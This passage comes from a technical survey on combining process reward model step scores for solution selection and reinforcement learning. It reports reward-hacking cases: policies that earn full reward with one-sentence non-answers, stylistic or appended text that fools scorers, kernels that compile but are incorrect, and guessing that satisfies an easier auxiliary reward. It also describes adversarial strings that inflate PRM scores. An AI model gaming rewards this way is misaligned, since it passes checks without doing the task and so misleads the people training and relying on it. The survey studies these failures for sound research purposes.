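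One study compared ten rules for combining the step scores. With the maximum, the step scorer selected better solutions than an outcome reward model on all three tasks. With the minimum or the product, it did worse than the outcome model but still better than no selection. On MATH, a majority vote did slightly better than the maximum.

They trace the result to errors by the model that finishes the solutions. A sound first line still leaves that model many chances to go wrong, so few of its completions succeed and the line gets a low label. Near the end there is little left to get wrong, and the labels are more accurate. This invented example has two attempts at one problem:

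| Attempt | Success forecasts | Minimum | Product | Maximum | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, six steps | 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.036 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Wrong, four steps | 0.35, 0.55, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.046 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The minimum compares the scores of the two opening lines, which mostly reflect how hard the problem is. The product penalises the correct attempt for its length. The maximum and the last score both compare late steps and favour the correct attempt.

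If the minimum performs poorly because early steps are underrated, more generous labels should improve its results. Wang, Li and colleagues tested this on GSM8K by comparing soft labels with hard labels, which count a step as correct if any completion succeeds. They used three seven-billion-parameter base models and eight completions per step.

| Labels and rule | Llemma | Llemma tuned on MetaMath | Mistral tuned on MetaMath |
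|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, maximum | 54.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% |
| Soft, minimum | 51.2% | 70.1% | 77.8% |
| Hard, maximum | 50.2% | 68.9% | 78.1% |
| Hard, minimum | 52.4% | 70.8% | 79.2% |

For every base model, the maximum worked best with soft labels and the minimum with hard ones. The arithmetic of eight completions fits this pattern. If a sound early step leads to a correct answer 30% of the time, its soft label is about 0.30, but it has a 94% chance of a hard label of 1. Hard labels also overrate bad steps. A wrong step from which the model recovers 10% of the time has a 57% chance of being labelled correct, and one such label is enough to give the whole solution a high score under the maximum.

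This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues, who multiplied the step scores, found hard labels better for selection after filtering their data. It can't be the whole explanation, because hard labels were also better for finding the first error, which doesn't involve combining scores.

Wang, Li and colleagues add a more general argument for the maximum, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments. They reason that if each solution had only one score, choosing the highest would fail with probability 1 − s_max, while choosing by the minimum would fail with the larger probability 1 − s_min. But the maximum and minimum of a single score are the same number, so both rules would choose the same solution.

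Further tests suggest that the maximum worked largely because it picked out late steps. Early scores were usually low, so leaving them out hardly changed the maximum's results. For most other rules and tasks, accuracy rose as the team included a few more steps from the end, then fell once they included the early ones. On MBPP, for example, summing the log-odds of every step's score gave 54.2% accuracy, while summing only the last three gave 57.8%. The outcome model reached 56.8%.

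Several scorers also became less accurate as the number of solutions to choose from grew towards 128, because a larger set was more likely to include a wrong solution that scored higher than the correct ones. This is a warning for training, which exposes the scorer to far more than 128 attempts.

### Matching the rule to the score

With correctness labels, the maximum carries almost no information. A wrong solution usually begins with at least one sound step, so its highest label is 1, the same as that of a correct solution. The minimum separates wrong solutions from correct ones perfectly, because an annotator who finds an error gives some step a 0. Wang, Li and colleagues use this to explain why the minimum and the product worked in OpenAI's 2023 study, in which Lightman and colleagues trained their scorer on human labels and found the two rules about equally good.

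*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared seven rules, including the maximum and the last score, on MATH problems. In general, the minimum worked well for best-of-N selection, and the product worked well for weighted voting, in which each attempt's score counts as votes for its answer. The last score did poorly with a scorer trained on human labels from PRM800K, but much better with one trained on Math-Shepherd, a dataset of Monte Carlo labels, and with one trained on both human step labels and final answers.

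Their accuracy tests help to explain this. On balanced sets of right and wrong examples, the scorer trained on human labels judged 80.4% of steps correctly but only 63.5% of final outcomes. The scorer trained on both kinds of label judged 79.8% of steps and 74.4% of outcomes correctly. If a scorer learned only to judge steps, its last score can't be a good guide to whether the final answer is right.

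*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the finding for correctness scores beyond mathematics. The researchers used a large language model to find the first bad step in solutions to college-level questions in 14 subjects, including law, history and biology. With a scorer trained on these labels, selecting solutions by their minimum step score worked better than using the average or the last score.

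Zhang and colleagues recommended the product or the minimum for correctness scores and the last score for forecasts, because the final forecast is already based on the whole solution.

Their detailed results support the advice less clearly than their summary does. They tested four scorers trained on Monte Carlo labels, each on attempts from two policies, which makes eight comparisons. Averaged over seven tests, the last score beat both other rules in only one of the eight. But most of its losses came from one multiple-choice test, MMLU STEM. Without that test, the last score wins five of the eight. A final step that only names an option may give a scorer little to evaluate.

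The clearest comparison is between two scorers built on the same Qwen model but trained on different labels. The table shows their average accuracy in choosing among eight attempts by the smaller policy.

| Labels | Tests | Last score | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | All seven | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | Without MMLU STEM | 65.0% | 63.5% | 64.0% |
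| Human (PRM800K) | All seven | 64.7% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Human (PRM800K) | Without MMLU STEM | 64.1% | 64.0% | 64.7% |

The best rule changes with the labels, as predicted, but the gaps between rules are about a point or less. They are small partly because the lowest score is often also the last one, so both rules use the same number. For four of the published scorers that Zhang and colleagues examined, this happened in more than 40% of attempts.

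Later papers use different rules. *SCAN* (2025) cleans up Monte Carlo labels and still selects by the minimum. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the scores from SCAN's model and from Math-Shepherd, but takes the minimum for scorers whose outputs are not probabilities of correctness. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the last score for every PRM it compares.

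These choices can affect which scorer appears better. In that last comparison, the new scorer slightly outperformed Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the model Zhang and colleagues had released. But the seven-billion-parameter version of that model does worse with the last step's score than with either of the other two rules, averaging 66.1% compared with 67.6% for the product. The rule may therefore account for some or all of the new scorer's lead.

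### Training on the best step

A rule for combining step scores can work well for selecting outputs but badly as a training reward. In selection, a high score on one step is a useful sign because the policy hasn't been rewarded for producing one such step and neglecting the rest. Training on the maximum would reward the policy for doing this.

When the reward is the maximum of the steps' correctness scores, the policy has an incentive to perfect only the easiest step. A restatement of the question is always correct, so it may score 0.99 without any mathematics. Once the policy reliably writes such a step, improving its algebra does not increase the reward.

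Rewarding the best step might stall learning under GRPO. Suppose each step has a 30% chance of a perfect score and each attempt has ten steps. About 97% of attempts then contain a perfect step, and in roughly 80% of groups of eight, every attempt does. All eight attempts in such a group earn the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Real scores are rarely exactly equal, which creates a different problem. If the highest step score is 0.990 in seven attempts and 0.995 in the eighth, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group. Training would then depend on tiny, probably meaningless differences in how the scorer rates each attempt's best step.

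If the step scores were forecasts of success, a trivial opening would earn less reward, because early forecasts tend to be low. The policy would instead gain by reaching a point where success looks likely, and a later blunder would not reduce its reward. It could also write text that makes the scorer's forecast too high, such as a confident claim to have checked the method.

Other rules that did well in the MiPS experiments have a milder form of the same bias. One averages the odds, s/(1 − s), which are 9 for a score of 0.90 and 99 for a score of 0.99. For the five-step example, the average is 11.3. Raising the third step from 0.30 to 0.90 increases the average to 13.0, but raising the first step from 0.95 to 0.99 increases it to 27.3. A policy trained on this rule would therefore get more reward for improving its best step than for fixing its worst.

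No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a language model on the maximum of a PRM's step scores, so these predictions rest on the arithmetic of the rule and on how policies have responded to other rewards.

### Training on the last step

If the last step's score accurately predicts success, rewarding it is close to rewarding a correct answer. Earlier steps still matter, because a mistake in them usually lowers the chance of success. Agent training often uses this kind of reward without a learned scorer. In *EPO* (2025), a model carries out tasks in simulated environments and receives a reward only on the final turn, 1 for success and 0 for failure. All the turns share this reward, so it doesn't indicate which of them helped.

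This reward also gives full credit to flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Scorers trained on Monte Carlo labels are especially likely to miss the flaws. Zhang and colleagues tested scorers on solutions with a correct answer and at least one wrong step. The Qwen scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels located the error in 3.8% of cases, compared with 38.2% for the version trained on human labels.

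Correctness scores make the last-score rule much worse. "So the answer is 12" can follow from a false line above it. A scorer that judges only whether the final step follows will score it highly, so the reward doesn't train the policy to fix the false line.

The policy may learn to stop early even when the forecasts are accurate. Suppose the forecasts for an unfinished solution are 0.60, 0.85 and 0.97, and writing out the answer would lower the last forecast to 0.90 because the policy sometimes makes mistakes. Stopping after the third step then earns more than finishing. The 0.97 forecast applies only if the solution is completed, so the designer needs a separate check that it contains an answer.

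The closest test of the last-score rule is Rahman and colleagues' process-aware reward, which depended only on the scorer's final verdict. When they did not enforce the answer format, the policy appended an unrelated problem that it could solve, which is the easy final step that the last-score rule would be expected to encourage.

### The maximum over successive versions of a program

Experiments have tested training on the maximum score when each step produces a complete program. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (*Kevin*, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The model wrote a kernel, saw the test results and revised it over several turns. An incorrect kernel scored 0. A correct one scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation.

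They first considered giving every turn the best score in its trajectory, but judged this wasteful because it ignores what each turn contributed. Their later versions gave each turn the discounted sum or the discounted maximum of its own score and the scores after it. The table applies these rules to an invented trajectory.

| Turn | Score | Best score for every turn | Sum, discount 0.4 | Maximum, discount 0.8 |
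|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.98 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Giving every turn the best score rewards the fourth turn as much as the third, even though the fourth made the kernel slower. The other two rules avoid this because they leave out scores from earlier turns. Both still give the failed first turn some credit for leading to a good kernel.

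The sum with a discount of 0.4 gave the best results over eight turns, although its first turns were weaker. The maximum with a discount of 0.8 did better with fewer turns. The sum's advantage over eight turns is surprising because Baronio and colleagues evaluated each trajectory by its fastest correct kernel, which is a maximum. The sum also rewards a second good kernel, and that extra signal may have helped the model learn. Their computing budget limited training runs to at most 80 updates, so the ranking might not hold in longer ones.

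Each kernel in this experiment is a whole attempt at the task, so the result says little about the maximum over the lines of a proof. It does bear on whether rewards from later turns lead a policy to neglect the early ones. The evidence on that is mixed:

- With 128 separate first attempts per task, the final Kevin model solved 76% of tasks, compared with 73% for a model trained on single turns. Its best kernels were slightly slower on average, at 0.65 times the standard speed compared with 0.70.
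- *Dr. Kernel* (2026) trained a model over up to three turns. Undiscounted credit for later scores improved its first attempts, which became much worse when each turn received only its own score.
- *MusaCoder* (2026) ties the whole trajectory's reward to the first turn's score and uses later turns only as a supplement. Without this tie, one measure of success over eight samples fell from 88.6% to 83.5%.

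An earlier trial by Baronio and colleagues comes closer to the predicted neglect, although it did not use the maximum. They gave partial rewards for kernels that compiled or ran. The model learned the part of the task that was easiest to score well on, writing kernels that compiled but were not correct.

### Tasks that need one good step

Outside language models, researchers have used the maximum where it matches the goal. Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of drug discovery. A program that proposes a sequence of molecules needs to find one excellent candidate, and a high total from many mediocre ones is useless. The Bellman equation relates the value of a situation to the values of those that may follow it. The researchers rewrote it for the expected maximum reward and proved that the resulting method converges.

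*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) introduces a version that also works when actions have partly random results. On two tasks in which a simulated robot had to reach a goal, this version learned better than standard methods that add up rewards. These experiments show that an algorithm can optimise a maximum, but their rewards did not come from a verifier judging steps of reasoning.

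Rewarding the best step makes sense when someone could keep that step and throw the rest away. A chemist can keep the best molecule, and an engineer can keep the fastest kernel. One valid counterexample refutes a conjecture however many failed candidates came before it. A line of a proof can't be kept on its own because it depends on the lines before it. A search agent is an intermediate case, since one good query may find the crucial document, but the agent still has to read and use it properly.

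Rewarding the maximum also encourages gambling, which is useful in discovery. Suppose the best score so far is 0.90. A safe step that scores 0.80 adds nothing to the maximum, while a gamble with a 10% chance of scoring 1 and a 90% chance of scoring 0 adds 0.01 on average. Under the sum, the safe step adds 0.80 and the gamble adds 0.10 on average. In a search for molecules, a failed gamble wastes one trial. For an agent that can delete files or send messages, a failed step may do lasting harm without lowering the maximum.

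## When the step scorer is wrong

A step score can be wrong by chance, which adds noise to the reward, or in a way that a policy learns to exploit. Exploitable errors do more harm in training because the policy produces more of whatever triggers them. The mean is less affected by chance errors than the minimum, but it is usually easier to exploit.

### False alarms and missed errors

Suppose a scorer gives 0.95 to steps it accepts and 0.20 to steps it rejects, and it wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, each independently of the others. It then has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of accepting every step in a sound twenty-step solution. In the other 64% of cases, the minimum drops from 0.95 to 0.20. A single wrong rejection lowers the mean only from 0.95 to 0.91, a twentieth of that drop. It divides the product by 4.75 and leaves the maximum unchanged.

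The maximum has the opposite weakness, because one wrongly accepted step can give a bad solution a high score. If the scorer wrongly accepts 5% of bad steps, a solution with twenty bad steps has a 64% chance of getting a score of 0.95.

Small errors in every score have a similar effect. If the scores of twenty equally good steps contain normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest score is on average about 0.09 below the true value and the highest about 0.09 above it. With five steps, each difference is about 0.06.

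The mean's advantage is smaller than these figures suggest, because averaging reduces the effect of real errors as well as false alarms. The table compares a sound solution with one of the same length that has a single wrong step. The scorer rejects 5% of sound steps, as before, and accepts the wrong step 30% of the time. Each entry is the chance that the sound solution scores higher, with a tie counted as half.

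| Rule | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, mean, product or geometric mean | 77% | 68% | 58% |
| Minimum | 76% | 62% | 50% |
| Last score, if the wrong step could be anywhere | 57% | 52% | 50% |
| Maximum | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rules in the first row all rank these solutions by how many steps the scorer rejected. The minimum depends only on whether the scorer rejected any step, and in a hundred steps the scorer almost always rejects at least one. If the false-alarm rate falls to 1%, the minimum and the mean are both right about 79% of the time for twenty-step solutions.

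GRPO can also undo the dilution. If all the attempts in a group are sound, their rewards differ only because of false alarms, and dividing by the standard deviation scales those differences up to the same overall size under either rule. The mean helps more when the rewards also differ for a valid reason, such as whether the answer is correct. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a false alarm that lowers the reward by 0.04 under the mean hardly matters, but a drop of 0.75 under the other rule can cancel most of that reward.

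### How accurate step scorers are now

Solutions in ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the earliest wrong step, average 7.1 steps. In *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the best PRM has an F1 score of 78.3. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-flash, two general models allowed to reason at length before judging, scored 80.1 and 84.4.

F1 combines two accuracies, and the rules differ in how much they depend on each. The minimum depends heavily on how often a scorer passes error-free solutions. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports both accuracies for a scorer with 14 billion parameters. The last two columns below convert its pass rate on error-free solutions into a false-alarm rate per step and a pass rate for twenty-step solutions, assuming that the scorer's errors are independent and that there are 7.1 steps per solution.

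| Problem set | First errors located | Correct solutions passed | Implied false alarms per step | Implied pass rate at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.3% | 93.4% | 1.0% | 83% |
| MATH | 72.2% | 88.0% | 1.8% | 70% |
| OlympiadBench | 70.8% | 77.4% | 3.5% | 49% |
| Omni-MATH | 72.5% | 78.3% | 3.4% | 50% |

On the two olympiad-level sets, the scorer would wrongly flag at least one step in about half of all sound twenty-step solutions. About 3% of sound hundred-step solutions would pass.

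These projections are probably too pessimistic, because false alarms tend to occur together. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 1,860 steps in 200 of leading models' solutions to recent olympiad problems, most of which asked for proofs or other open-ended answers. The best verifier, GPT-5, had accuracies on sound and faulty steps with an arithmetic mean of 86.5% and a harmonic mean of 85.8%, which implies about 94% on one kind of step and 79% on the other. Even if the 94% is for sound steps, independent false alarms would let only 58% of sound solutions of average length pass. But the two means for whole solutions imply that GPT-5 passed at least 86% of the sound ones. Many of its false alarms must therefore have been in solutions that contained a real error anyway, where they do less harm to the minimum.

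Dedicated PRMs did much worse on these problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best PRM in Sun and colleagues' comparison, had an F1 score of 37.3, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench. Its balanced accuracy on individual steps was 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. When a verifier does this, the minimum of its step scores is high for almost any solution.

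Accuracy also drops outside mathematics. On science and logic problems, the best PRM that Sun and colleagues tested averaged 37.4, compared with 64.4 for Gemini-3.8-flash. On solutions that contained an error, the four strongest PRMs missed the first error in 53% of cases on average and rejected an earlier, sound step in 23%. The four strongest general models averaged 27% and 29%, though GPT-5.5, in its faster mode, rejected an earlier sound step in 42% of cases. Using the minimum with a PRM would therefore leave many errors unpenalized, while using it with a general model would produce more false alarms.

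### Cleaning the labels

Some of the step scorer's errors come from its training labels. Monte Carlo labels can be wrong in both directions, as the MiPS experiments showed. *SCAN* relates the label errors to self-confidence, which is how often the model that completes the solutions solves the problem from scratch. The labels tend to put the first error too early when self-confidence is low, and too late when a strong model finds the problem easy.

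The method mostly keeps problems with high self-confidence, meaning the model often solves them from scratch. It also divides the success rate from a given step by the self-confidence, capping the result at 1. If a model solves a problem half the time from scratch and 40% of the time from a given step, the step's label becomes 0.80 instead of 0.40. The method applies these soft labels close to the apparent error, where the labels are least certain.

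In a test against human labels, the method reduced the share of noisy labels from 56.2% to 19.1% with one completing model and from 51.8% to 29.4% with another. Some of this improvement probably comes from leaving out hard problems.

The headline rise in ProcessBench F1, from 19.9 to 59.1, compares an untrained model asked to judge the steps with a scorer trained on the cleaned labels. A scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels reached 28.9, and one trained on human labels reached 56.5, so the cleaned labels did slightly better than the human ones on average.

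A designer who picks a scorer for its F1 score could end up with far more false alarms, which matter when the minimum step score is used. On OlympiadBench, the scorer trained on cleaned labels passed only 47.8% of correct solutions, while the one trained on human labels passed 87.3%. The first scorer located more of the errors, 44.2% compared with 35.7%.

The cleaning method also can't detect a flaw that did not affect the answer, because it assumes that a solution with the right answer has no wrong steps. In a small check, the scorer detected 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical ones.

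### Different rules for validity and redundancy

If averaging reduces noise, it should help most with the noisiest scores. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides an early test with its ReasonEval method. For each step, ReasonEval estimates three probabilities: that the step is right and useful, right but useless, or wrong. A step's validity score is the probability that it is right, and its redundancy score is the probability that it is right but useless. A solution's validity is the minimum of its steps' validity scores, and its redundancy is the maximum of their redundancy scores.

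Xia and colleagues compared the minimum validity score and the maximum redundancy score with two averages. They used AUC, the chance that a score correctly ranks a random flawed solution against a random clean one. They report that the minimum did much better than both averages for validity, while averages did slightly better than the maximum for redundancy. They suggest that redundancy scores are less accurate and that averaging reduces the noise.

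The large margin seems to be a mistake. The minimum's figures are identical to those the paper lists elsewhere for a different task, locating the wrong step, and the arithmetic mean's figures match those for another way of scoring validity. The paper's separate results for judging whole solutions allow a fairer comparison between the minimum and the geometric mean. The minimum scores higher for six of the seven scorers, by 2.4 points on average, but for the three most accurate scorers the two rules differ by at most 0.6 points.

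The redundancy figures don't have this problem. The arithmetic mean beats the maximum for all seven scorers, by an average of 1.1 points. This fits the explanation about noise, since AUC was only about 63 to 66 for redundancy, compared with 80 to 91 for validity. Averaging may also suit redundancy better because a solution with six useless steps is more redundant than a solution with one.

### How many steps have to fool the scorer

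Random scoring errors stay at the same rate throughout training, but a policy can learn to trigger errors that raise its score. It therefore matters how many such errors it needs to get a high score for the whole attempt. Suppose all twenty steps of an attempt are bad and score 0.30 each, and that a certain wording raises a bad step's score to 0.95.

- **Maximum:** one use of the trick earns 0.95.
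- **Last score:** one use is also enough, in the final step.
- **Mean:** each use adds about 0.03, so sixteen uses raise the reward above 0.80.
- **Product:** each use multiplies the reward by about 3.2, but one remaining bad step still costs more than two thirds of it.
- **Minimum:** the reward stays at 0.30 until the trick has worked on all twenty steps.

The mean also requires twenty successes for the full 0.95, but it increases with each one, so a policy can learn the trick gradually. Most attempts have only a few bad steps, and under the minimum the policy has to disguise only those.

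Taking the minimum gives strong protection if the scorer's errors on bad steps are independent. If a solution has three bad steps and each has a 30% chance of getting a good score, all three will get one only 2.7% of the time.

Most of the protection disappears if the scorer accepts the bad steps for a shared reason. Suppose that one attempt in five uses a style that makes the scorer accept every step, and that in the other attempts each bad step independently has a 12.5% chance of passing. Each bad step still has a 30% chance of passing overall, but all three now pass in about 20% of attempts, and about 99% of those attempts use the shared style. Training with the minimum would therefore reinforce the style far more than any disguise that works on only one step.

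*Reward Under Attack*, by Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), tested how PRMs behave when something optimises against them. The team took the minimum step score as the reward for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the last step score for two Skywork PRMs. In one test, a program searched for short strings of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On problems not used in the search, the smaller Skywork model's reward rose from 0.31 to 0.92, while the Qwen model's fell slightly, from 0.29 to 0.25.

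Tiwari and colleagues attribute the resistance to the attack to the minimum, since text that raises one step's score can lower another's. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the scorer. The larger Skywork model also resisted the attack, with a rise of only 0.06, although it used the last score. The program also put the text after the solution for Skywork, where the last score is taken, and before the solution for Qwen.

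The minimum's apparent strength did not carry over to training. The team trained a small policy with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME. With the Qwen scorer and the minimum, the policy learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. Its reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates, and its accuracy fell to 0%. The minimum requires every step to pass, which is easy to satisfy when the policy can write only one step. The result resembles the empty answers that appeared with PURE.

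When the reward was the last step's score from the smaller Skywork scorer, it rose above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. To find out what the policy had learned, the team had another model reword the policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward dropped from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the untrained policy, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. The policy had little room to raise its reward by solving more problems, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters can solve almost none of these. Easier problems might have led to less reward hacking.

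In another of the team's tests, removing the question lowered the Qwen scorer's reward by only 0.07 on average. This suggests why one style can work on every problem. If a score hardly depends on the question, text that scores high on one problem will probably score high on others.

### Remedies and their costs

A softer minimum can reduce the effect of false alarms, but only if it is quite soft. With nineteen steps at 0.95 and one false alarm at 0.20, PURE's transform at its training temperature of 0.1 gives 0.21, almost the same as the strict minimum. The harmonic mean gives 0.80, and the transform at a temperature of 1 gives 0.87. Each of these rules reduces the penalty for a real error by just as much as for a false alarm.

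A low quantile ignores the very lowest scores. The next table compares taking the second-lowest of twenty scores as the reward with using three independent scorers. Each scorer wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps.

| Method | Sound solutions that get a low reward | What it takes to hide one bad step |
|---|---|---|
| One scorer, lowest step | 64% | Fooling the scorer |
| One scorer, second-lowest step | 26% | Nothing |
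| Majority of three scorers on each step, then the lowest step | 14% | Fooling two scorers |
| Lowest score from any of three scorers | 95% | Fooling all three |

Scoring a solution by its second-lowest step score lets a policy include one false line without penalty, which would defeat the purpose in a proof unless the error also spoiled a later line. If the quantile is defined as a share of the steps, a policy can also hide more errors by padding its solution, because a rule that ignores the lowest score out of twenty would ignore the lowest two out of forty.

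If the three scorers' numbers are averaged instead of put to a vote, a single false alarm lowers a step's score only from 0.95 to 0.70. Almost every sound twenty-step solution would contain a step with one false alarm, but only 14% would contain a step scoring below 0.50.

In practice, scorers make many of the same mistakes. Rahman and colleagues compared their larger model's labels with their own judgments of 788 steps. A single check matched their judgments on 76% of steps, and a majority vote of sixteen checks matched on 89%. If the checks had erred independently and at the same rate on every step, the vote would have matched on almost 99%. Sixteen checks also take sixteen times as much computation as one. Rahman and colleagues used that computation once, to label training data, but a designer who used voting in the reward itself would need it for every attempt.

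Repeated checks by one model do little against an exploit that works on that model every time. Using different models should help more. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs with different weaknesses but did not test this. A worst-case ensemble, which takes the lowest score from any scorer, offers the strongest protection if the scorers have different blind spots, but it also accumulates every scorer's false alarms (last row of the table). A designer could use it only when the scorers strongly disagree about a step, though a false alarm from one scorer also produces strong disagreement.

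A scorer can also report how reliable each score is. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a PRM to predict both the chance of success μ and a concentration κ, which is higher when the prediction is more certain. The uncertainty of a step's score is

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) ÷ (κ + 1))

A step with μ = 0.80 has an uncertainty, σ, of 0.10 if κ is 15 and 0.20 if κ is 3. To choose among sixteen attempts, the team averaged μ over the steps of each attempt and subtracted a penalty for the share of steps with high uncertainty. Across four scorers, this raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over an ordinary PRM. The team did not use the method to train a policy. Subtracting σ from each score before taking the minimum could discourage a policy from writing text unlike anything in the scorer's training data, if the scorer assigns high uncertainty to such text.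 It would also lower the reward for sound but unusual steps.

The GPRM scorer addresses false alarms by using the rest of the solution when it scores a step. Most PRMs receive only the earlier steps, so they may reject an exploratory step that proves useful later. In the team's analysis, adding the later steps cut the share of cases in which the scorer misplaced the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%. Such a scorer could also detect when nothing follows an opening sentence, which might prevent the one-sentence exploit. In training, the later steps are already available because the policy has finished its attempt. A step-by-step search, however, would have to complete every candidate solution before scoring its steps.

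## Gates and priorities among scores

Apart from the last-score rule, every rule compared so far gives the same result if two steps swap scores. But a designer may want one score to take priority, so that good steps are rewarded only if the final answer is right. Most of the evidence on such rules comes from training that scores one answer on several criteria, such as correctness and brevity, and only a little comes from training that scores successive steps.

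### Three ways to give a score priority

A gate sets the reward to zero unless some condition holds. A veto sets it to zero if a critical step fails. Conditional credit rewards the main goal and adds a bonus for other scores only if the attempt reaches that goal. The table applies these rules to the attempt with step scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, which have a mean of 0.80.

| Rule | Reward if the answer is right | Reward if it is wrong |
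|---|---|---|
| Addition: 1 for a right answer, plus the mean | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| Gate: the mean if the answer is right, otherwise 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Veto: the mean, or 0 if any step scores below 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional credit: 1 for a right answer, plus a fifth of the mean | 1.16 | 0 |

Some methods described earlier contain a small gate. PROSE, for example, gives zero to an attempt without a readable final answer. *CARE* (2026) uses a veto, multiplying a checklist score by pass-or-fail tests for known hacks. *StructReward* (2026) gives credit for steps only if the answer is correct. A correct answer earns 0.25, and steps that match a reference solution can add up to about 0.86. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.10, for its format.

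The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training agents with a chain of gates, which are checks run in a fixed order where the first failure sets the reward. A malformed tool call or an exit before a minimum number of calls earns −0.1, and running out of time earns 0. Only an attempt that passes the final task check earns 1. Individual steps can lose reward for tool errors but never gain any, so an agent earns nothing by padding its work with extra steps. The minimum number of calls discourages it from stopping early.

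### From criteria to steps

Some of the evidence about criteria should also apply to steps. A sum doesn't show whether points came from an easy step or a hard one, and GRPO rescales rewards the same way whatever they measure.

But a policy can avoid a veto by leaving out the step that would trigger it, which it can't do with a criterion. Criteria also keep their meaning from one attempt to the next, while the third step of one solution may do something quite different from the third step of another, so it is hard to decide in advance which step is critical. Finally, brevity often competes with correctness, while a sound early step usually makes later steps easier, so a policy probably has less incentive to favor easy scores among steps.

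The final answer is a more practical gate than any single step, because every complete attempt has one and a program can find it. The results below therefore apply best to gates on the final answer and least well to gates on individual steps.

### Why training can settle on the easier reward

In October 2026, Li, Woo and colleagues proved in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that a rule treating two rewards alike, each either 0 or 1, can lead training to the easier one from any starting point. The primary reward might be for a correct answer and the auxiliary one for a short response.

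The policy chooses among three strategies. Guessing always earns the auxiliary reward and, with probability η, also earns the primary reward. Working the problem out earns both rewards with probability η; otherwise, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, or nothing. The third strategy earns nothing.

The combined reward is f(1,0) when only the primary reward is earned, f(0,1) when only the auxiliary reward is earned, f(1,1) when both are, and f(0,0) when neither is. The theorem assumes that f is symmetric, so f(1,0) = f(0,1), that one success earns more than none, and that two successes earn at least as much as one. Both η and ρ must be below 1.

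The two useful strategies have the same chance η of earning f(1,1), so that part cancels when we compare them. In the remaining cases, guessing always has one success, while working has one only with probability ρ. Guessing is therefore ahead by

(1 − η) × (1 − ρ) × (f(1,0) − f(0,0))

Suppose η is 0.10, ρ is 0.90 and the scores are added. Guessing then scores 1.10 on average and working scores 1.01, even though working gives the right answer 91% of the time and guessing only 10%.

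The proof uses GRPO's average update, without sampling noise. An attempt's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so guessing has the larger average advantage whatever the rest of the group does. In one calculation, the policy began by working 45% of the time and guessing 5%. Working became more common at first, but guessing then overtook it and reached 99% after about 10,000 updates.

The model generously assumes that a guess is right as often as working produces an answer that is both right and short. If guesses were right only 1% of the time in the example, the two strategies would tie at 1.01, and at lower rates the sum would favour working. The model also assumes that the policy can't improve at either strategy. Whether a real policy collapses therefore depends on how good its guesses are and how quickly its reasoning improves.

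### Small weights and the minimum

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a response under 200 tokens. In the table, pass@4 is the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts. The other columns are shares of single attempts.

| Training reward | pass@4 | Correct | Short | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.6% | 4.9% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
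| Correctness only | 63.4% | 50.3% | 19.9% | 11.8% |
| Sum | 22.0% | 20.7% | 100% | 20.7% |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 21.3% | 20.0% | 100% | 20.0% |
| Minimum | 21.9% | 20.5% | 100% | 20.5% |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 58.1% | 43.8% | 70.5% | 33.2% |

With the sum, the policy learned to guess, writing only an answer of about nine tokens. This earned 1.21 on average, more than the 0.70 that the policy trained on correctness alone would have earned.

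The weighted-sum result is more surprising, because training settled on guessing, which earned 0.28, when the policy trained on correctness alone would have earned 0.47 under the same rule. Li and colleagues trace this to GRPO's normalisation. If no attempt in a group is correct, short attempts earn 0.1 and the rest earn 0. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the short attempts the same advantage as if they had earned 1. So on hard problems, where every attempt may be wrong, giving brevity a small weight doesn't limit its influence on training.

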